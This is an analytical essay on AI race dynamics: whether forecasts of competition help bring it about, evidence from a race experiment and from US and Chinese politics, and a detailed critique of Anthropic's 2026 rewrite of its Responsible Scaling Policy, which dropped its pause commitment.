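*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, comes closer to the subject of AI. Participants recruited online played in pairs as companies developing a technology. Each round, a company moved forward one step if it chose Safe and one and a half if it chose Unsafe. Unsafe also paid more right away. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, and the company in front when the game ended won a prize worth £2.

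A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment.

The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People who faced a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those who faced 60%, and people's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that group played more safely or less safely than the others.

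The strongest other pattern they found was that people copied their rivals. When a player had just chosen Safe and was roughly level with a rival, the rival's Unsafe choice raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by 80 to 90%.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both had played safely, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This pattern was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113) that differed only by leaving out each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest the opposite: those further behind were less likely to choose it again. The result is a reasonable hypothesis for a new experiment, but the evidence is too weak for a planner to cite it as established.

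The experiment also doesn't test whether assuming competition helps to cause it, because every pair competed under the same rules and knew it. Researchers could test this by truthfully telling some pairs that most players in one earlier session chose Safe, and telling others that most players in a different session chose Unsafe. If the second group played less safely, their expectations would have changed their behavior. The copying makes this result plausible, since people who respond to what a rival has just done may also respond to what they expect the rival to do next.

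### Talk of a race in Washington and Beijing

The evidence on law and funding comes from politics rather than laboratories. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that supporters warned of losing to China without it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that advertisements for the ban told viewers "we can't let China get the upper hand".

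*Mutually Assured Deregulation* documents similar arguments in companies' advice on the government's AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state rules could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly to protect national security. Arbel and Tokson quote a more recent military order in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

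These statements show that people use the race as an argument against restraint, but not how often the argument works. The argument doesn't always work, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban. Some legislators who cite China would oppose regulation anyway. Arbel and Tokson allow for this when they say a race may put real pressure on developers or merely give them "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety.

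A forecast of competition can help make itself true even when it is used as an excuse. If legislators believe China won't slow down and therefore drop a rule that would have slowed every American developer, those developers will go faster than they would have under the rule. The forecast that nobody will slow down then becomes more accurate, whatever China does.

Chinese leaders talk about competition too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that in 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to take the high ground in core AI technologies. It also suggests that thinking about a race helped soften China's 2023 rules on generative AI. The final version dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Outsiders cannot see how Beijing made that decision, so the link to the race is an inference from public statements.

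### Would there be a race without the talk?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the AI race between the United States and China began largely as a fiction. Americans spoke of a race to superintelligence before there was good evidence that China's government was in one, and their talk could help make the race real.

The strongest reply is that China and the United States would be rivals in any case. The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and Xi's instruction dates from the following year. The $47.5 billion chip fund that China announced in May 2024 was the third such round of state investment in a decade. Werner presents the fund as part of China's response to American export controls, but the investment policy is older than those controls.

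This reply doesn't fully answer Ó hÉigeartaigh's point. A government can want a strong AI industry without racing to build superintelligence. Countries could have been competing over their AI industries in 2018 while the race to superintelligence was still mostly an American idea.

Chinese companies have since moved closer to that idea. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies that were explicitly aiming for superintelligence by 2025. American talk may have encouraged this, but American products are a simpler explanation. Arbel and Tokson describe how OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without revealing much about its methods. Competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, which gave engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek a good reason to copy o1, whatever American politicians were saying. DeepSeek released its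 own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1.

Arbel and Tokson themselves expect normal competition to continue even if politicians stop calling it a race. Companies would still want customers and armies would still want better weapons. States may also have a stronger reason to compete. If AI systems take over AI research, the leader's advantage could grow until nobody can catch up, as believers in the dominance doctrine expect. Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh himself as saying that a leader could plausibly turn its position into a lasting global advantage at some point. A government that reached this conclusion from its own research would have reason to race even if its rivals said nothing.

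How much talk of competition adds to it depends on how strongly each country responds to the other's spending. Suppose a false alarm leads the United States to spend an extra $10 billion a year on AI, and the United States and China then each add 50 cents for every extra dollar they see the other spend. Each response is smaller than the last, and together they end up spending an extra $20 billion a year, $13.3 billion of it American. The total would be $100 billion if each responded with 90 cents, and $10 billion if China didn't respond at all. These figures are invented, but they show why people who agree that a forecast was false can still disagree about how much harm it did.

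Nobody has measured how China actually responds to what the United States says and does about AI. Researchers could compare changes in Chinese budgets and official plans with the dates of American speeches, product releases and export controls. If the changes follow products and controls but not speeches, American actions matter more than rhetoric. Assuming a race could still matter, because officials who assume one are more likely to impose controls and approve new data centres. But softening the language would achieve little while those policies stayed the same.

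### Signs that a speaker's forecast matters

Most people who predict an AI race have no effect on whether it happens. A planner can judge whether a forecast might help bring about what it predicts by checking whether the speaker can influence the outcome, whether the people who will decide it are listening, and whether it depends on what those people expect.

| Forecast | Influence over the outcome | Public audience | Depends on expectations |
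|---|---|---|---|
| The US Treasury Secretary says the Chinese won't pause. | Large, since the government could offer China a deal | Yes, including Beijing | Yes, unless China would race whatever it expected |
| A little-known blogger says the same. | Almost none | Hardly any | Yes |
| A developer's chief executive tells staff that the industry won't slow down. | Considerable, through the company's own schedule | Staff, and rivals if it leaks | Yes |
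| An analyst predicts how many chips an existing factory will make next month. | Almost none | Perhaps | Very little |

Keeping a forecast private removes only some of the danger, because a president who assumes that China will refuse a deal may still never offer one.

Speakers who find all three signs in their own case should still say what they believe and not pretend to be hopeful, since other people need accurate forecasts too. But they can also say what the forecast depends on. "China won't pause" encourages listeners to give up. "I don't expect China to accept a pause unless both sides can inspect each other's data centres, and we haven't offered that" may be just as pessimistic, but it shows American officials what to work on and Chinese officials what to ask for.

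Merton's bank example suggests that a government might need much more than careful wording. The bank's president could have truthfully told depositors that the bank was sound, and each would still have had reason to withdraw their money before the others did. Merton observed that bank failures fell sharply after the United States introduced deposit insurance, which meant that depositors no longer had to worry about what the others would do. A government that wants its rival to expect restraint could likewise publish the terms on which it would stop and let inspectors into one of its data centres before asking for anything in return.

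## Applying the checks: Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a public, voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, included a commitment to pause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

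On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a rewritten version 3.0, which drops this general commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic put both its commitment to pause and its reasons for dropping it in writing, so anyone can apply the four checks to its exact words. The case matters beyond Anthropic because, according to GovAI, policies of this kind served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

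### What Anthropic had promised

Under the old policy, once a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and began using ASL-3 in May 2025, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the last before the rewrite, set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. It could first use interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers, if they gave the same assurance. Otherwise, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where the danger was theft, delete the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

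Under an escape clause in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic's models would add little to the danger. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

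The old promise therefore always had an exception for competition. But Anthropic had to stop by default, and could use the exception only if a particular rival had behaved recklessly or was about to.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For less severe dangers, such as models that help amateurs make known biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations. Its plans and recommendations differ more for AI that could automate AI research. In that case, the company plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and pursue ambitious security projects. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including hostile states and the developer's own chief executive,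 could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves.

The plan lists work that might not achieve the result the recommendation describes. The old policy would have required a pause if the work fell short. Anthropic now writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with several ways for outsiders and employees to monitor it. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", and promises to try not to weaken one merely because it can't achieve it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal set in February was to become at least as good at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company met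 that goal on 6 October, ahead of the 1 January 2027 deadline.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report explaining the dangers of its models and why their benefits justify the risk. Much of the old escape clause survives in these reports as a duty to explain. If the company concludes that AI is imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and decides to proceed partly because its rivals would impose that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and list what it did to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees its mission.

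Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers models above the threshold for automated research and omits information they would need to judge the risk. They see a nearly complete version, must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their own conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, put the acceleration at less than double. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that METR calculated it as 1.97 times from figures in the private version. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed.

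Without METR, the public would probably not have learned how close the decision was. But a reviewer can only publish its disagreement, and Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide whether to go ahead.

### The appendix on competitors

Version 3.0 does contain two promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

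One duty applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can. Carlsmith called this kind of delay burning a lead. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

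The other promise applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of safety, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does.

Under another clause, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match an individual safeguard adopted by a competitor if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic "will not necessarily delay" anything in the meantime.

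| Situation | Does the appendix require Anthropic to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads. | Yes, until it can show that the risk is contained or it loses its lead |
| Rivals are close, and all of them are careful. | Yes, until it is at least as careful as they are |
| Rivals are close, and at least one is careless. | No |
| Rivals are close, and nobody can tell how careful they are. | No, though Anthropic must use its best judgment about which situation it is in |

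The bottom two rows describe the race most strategists believe they are in, and probably Anthropic's position in November. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Even if its next model does, Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no rival would soon catch up, since Amodei wrote that month that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart".

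The rewrite therefore reversed the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop unless a reckless rival gave it a reason to continue, whereas now it may continue unless it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that its rivals are careful.

### Changes since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December.

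| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Clearer definition of the research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover |
| 3.2 (29 April) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 (26 May) | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 (8 July) | New definition of the research threshold; at least 200 employees, instead of all cleared staff, receive complete Risk Reports |

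Some readers had wondered whether Anthropic would stop only in the circumstances covered by the three clauses. In April, the company clarified that it would "strongly consider pausing" in others. Anthropic was always free to pause, so the change shows its attitude but doesn't commit it to anything.

The new definition of the threshold also determines when the promises to delay apply. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. It would not count the threshold as met if AI tools merely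 kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect when AI starts to dramatically improve itself, and that this had proved hard to define.

None of the revisions added an explicit promise to join a general pause, although in June Favaro and Clark had written that they expected Anthropic to do so. The appendix comes close to making that promise. If every rival verifiably stopped, Anthropic would be clearly in the lead and would have to delay any highly capable model until it could argue that the risk was contained. But rivals would have to infer this from the appendix, and Anthropic alone would judge its argument.

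### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's defence

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. One was that the company had hoped evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was usually ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

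Anthropic's second reason was that American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Its third was that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that described the security needed to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but decided that this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

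Karnofsky, who led the drafting, defended the change by arguing that targets a company can't reach distort its assessment of risk. If employees know that finding a model dangerous would oblige the company to build impossible safeguards or stop indefinitely, they will feel pressure to find it safe. An entry on the policy page suggests that this was already a practical concern. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and "more subjective than we would like".

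The same entry supports the critics, since it means Anthropic removed the rule when it was close to taking effect. A company worried only about biased assessments could have kept the rule and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky agreed that the evidence was likely to stay too ambiguous to persuade others, so a company that stopped because of it might stop alone. He thought a company in that position should aim for the greatest reduction in risk per unit of business cost. This is a sensible way to spend a fixed budget, but it doesn't determine how large the budget should be. Suppose one safeguard costs $10 million and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, while another costs $1 billion and lowers it by 2 points. The first reduces risk five times as much per dollar, so the company should buy it first. It still has to decide whether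 to buy the second. Under the old policy, if the risk was unacceptable without the second safeguard, the company had to buy it or stop.

He also attached the condition that Anthropic should not go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. This goes further than the appendix, which requires nothing until rivals are already careful or far behind. But Anthropic has not put this condition in the policy, and it would need a standard for when a pause "looks possible". When Altman raised the idea of a joint pause in September, someone at Anthropic should have been able to look up whether that met the standard.

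None of these reasons fully explains why Anthropic couldn't keep the old escape clause. If the strongest safeguards were impossible to build, its rivals wouldn't have them either, and Anthropic could have used the clause once a rival crossed a threshold. In version 3.0, Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". It preferred to change the rule early and openly rather than rely on the clause later. That preference is reasonable, but it meant giving up the rule even in cases the clause would never have covered, such as Anthropic crossing a threshold first.

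### Objections on LessWrong

Critics raised three main objections on LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky's defence appeared. One was that Anthropic's employees had presented the policy as binding. In October 2023, for example, Evan Hubinger published a post there titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. The company itself, in the introduction to version 2.2, described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

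Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company always called the policy a living document and published every change. Readers of the footnote also knew that competition might loosen the requirements. But other people can't rely much on a promise if the company revises it when keeping it becomes hard. The harm could be practical as well as moral, because Amodei's Race to the Top works less well if rivals suspect Anthropic will abandon the practices it wants them to copy.

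The critics also objected to the idea that a cautious company should stay in the race because its rivals are less cautious. They argued that a company is cautious only if it acts cautiously, and that willingness to stop was part of what made Anthropic cautious. Without it, Anthropic might still be safer than its rivals, but in the invented example of two developers, being safer did not by itself justify racing.

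One answer is Karnofsky's argument about distortion, that a company might behave more cautiously under modest rules it follows than under strict ones that tempt it to misjudge its own models. Version 3.0 kept the ASL-3 protections and added Risk Reports, which are real precautions. Whether they make up for the lost commitment depends on what Anthropic would have done when the commitment took effect, which nobody can now observe.

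The last objection was that leading developers regret a lack of political will that they could help to create. If legislators hear the company best known for caution call unilateral restraint unrealistic, they may conclude that restraint is unrealistic in general. Karnofsky doubted that a lone pause would build political will, since he expected some rivals to treat it as an opportunity. That answers people who wanted Anthropic to pause in February, but the critics could have accepted much less, such as a promise to pause at a defined point. Such a promise requires little of a company until it reaches that point, and meanwhile gives legislators evidence that a leading developer expects the point to come.

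### Could the constraint prove false?

The central argument of version 3.0 is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe". Almost no event could count against a claim that something *could* happen. The sentence fails the first check because Anthropic didn't specify how long the pause would last, which rivals would continue or how much less safe the world would be. Kaplan's remark also fails, unless he said elsewhere which competitors he meant and how fast they would have to move to be "blazing".

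Anthropic did better with the obstacles it described in the announcement. It said that no company can yet protect its weights from the most capable states. A single company doing so would disprove this, and the claim also makes clear who could help. Anthropic also said that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level." That could change within months, and to some extent it did, as the later proposals in Congress showed.

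A constraint that passes this check is useful only if the planner revisits it. Anthropic could do this in each Risk Report by stating whether its three reasons for dropping the commitment still hold.

### Does Anthropic count its own conduct as fixed?

The sentence "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" describes a decision as an inability. Anthropic may be unable to build the safeguards for the highest level of security alone, but its old policy required it to pause in that case, and it can pause without anyone's help.

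Dropping the commitment could also mean that Anthropic expected to break a promise to pause and was honest enough not to make one, like Professor Procrastinate declining the review. That is a good reason not to promise, but the professor could instead have accepted and given the editor a deposit to keep if the review never came. Similarly, Anthropic could have given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to halt training.

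Anthropic's later actions show how much was within its control. In November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence than the summer's pauses that the company can hold back when it chooses. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

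These decisions show that a frontier developer can treat its schedule as something it controls. They don't prove that Anthropic could have kept the old commitment, which might have required a much longer stop. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

Other parts of the policy pass the checks. In Risk Reports, Anthropic must admit when it thinks its own models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the danger from its rivals' models, so it can't leave its own contribution out of the total risk. In its promises to delay, Anthropic also treats its conduct as something that can vary, though only in the two situations they cover.

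In the same November essay, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He attached no condition about competitors. If stopping alone can be right in that case, even though others would carry on, then the argument in version 3.0 can hold only in some cases, depending on how dangerous Anthropic thinks its next system is.

### Do the payoffs support continuing?

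Anthropic's argument is about the total risk from all developers, which is the right quantity to consider. But like any second-best argument, it requires estimating the effects, and neither the policy nor the announcement contains an estimate of how a pause would change rivals' speed, their safety or the chance of new laws. In the invented example, the case for pausing depended heavily on those effects.

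Anthropic's policy does make one claim about payoffs, which is that if careful developers paused, they "would lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". That overstates the loss from a short pause. A company that stops training new models keeps its staff, existing models and customers for a while, and can put more people to work on safety. After a year or two, though, it might no longer have a model advanced enough for the most useful experiments.

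Anthropic might also lose influence over its competitors, but Amodei has since written in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz highlighted this admission because it means Anthropic could still push its rivals towards safety from second place.

The special rule for Risk Reports would produce some of the missing evidence, because Anthropic would have to compare itself with its competitors and describe the benefits of continuing. But the rule applies only once Anthropic has concluded that the risk across the industry is high. Anthropic changed its commitment first and promised the analysis for later, so the evidence is lacking on this check.

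### Could the change have increased the pressure?

Anthropic's announcement gives critics some grounds for applying the fourth check. The company wrote that within a few months of its first RSP, "both OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks." If Anthropic's example could lead competitors to adopt stricter rules, dropping its commitment could make it easier for them to relax theirs. An executive at another company who wanted to drop a similar pledge could now cite Anthropic, which made the pledge first.

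There is little sign so far that this has happened. In August, six months after Anthropic's change, OpenAI's policy still contained a pledge to pause. Anthropic's openness might even have helped the case for regulation by making it clear to legislators that voluntary promises weren't enough.

Researchers could look for the effect by comparing other developers' safety policies before and after February and asking those developers' staff whether anyone used Anthropic's decision in an internal argument. Until they do, nobody can say whether the revision raised competitive pressure, lowered it or made no difference.

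### Which sense of endorsement fits?

In the revision, Anthropic cites competition to excuse its conduct, giving its rivals' likely behaviour as a reason why its own rule should no longer bind it. The excuse may be a good one, but that depends on the estimates missing from the third check. A company that asks the public to accept such an excuse should supply them.

The charge of approving of competition does not fit here, because Anthropic calls the situation a collective action problem. It recommends that third parties with authority over every relevant developer judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate.

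Anthropic is also still looking for alternatives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for developers to slow down, and in October the company planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported. The critics have a narrower case here. The rewrite removed one alternative, a conditional promise that Anthropic could have kept by itself, and the company has since proposed nothing that replaces it.

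The fourth check did not settle whether the revision helps sustain competition, so critics who accuse Anthropic of this should present it as a suspicion.

### Rewriting the sentence

The contested sentence about the industry-wide recommendations is "But we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic could have written something like this instead:

> We have decided not to promise to follow these recommendations on our own. We expect that if we paused for six months while OpenAI and Google DeepMind continued, the total risk of catastrophe would rise. Each Risk Report will give our evidence, including what we lost by pausing in the past and how our rivals responded. If both companies agree to pause under outside inspection, we will pause too.

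The period and the companies are examples, and Anthropic would have to choose ones it believed in. It would then be making a forecast that evidence could undermine, and by saying "decided" it would admit that the choice is its own. Outsiders could use the promised evidence to examine the payoffs. The final sentence would give OpenAI and Google a reason to expect Anthropic to show restraint if they did. Anthropic's lawyers would probably want to ask the Justice Department about that sentence first.

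Under the new wording, Anthropic would also have to report publicly if its next few pauses did it little harm and its rivals didn't speed up. Employees and legislators could then reasonably ask for the old commitment back.
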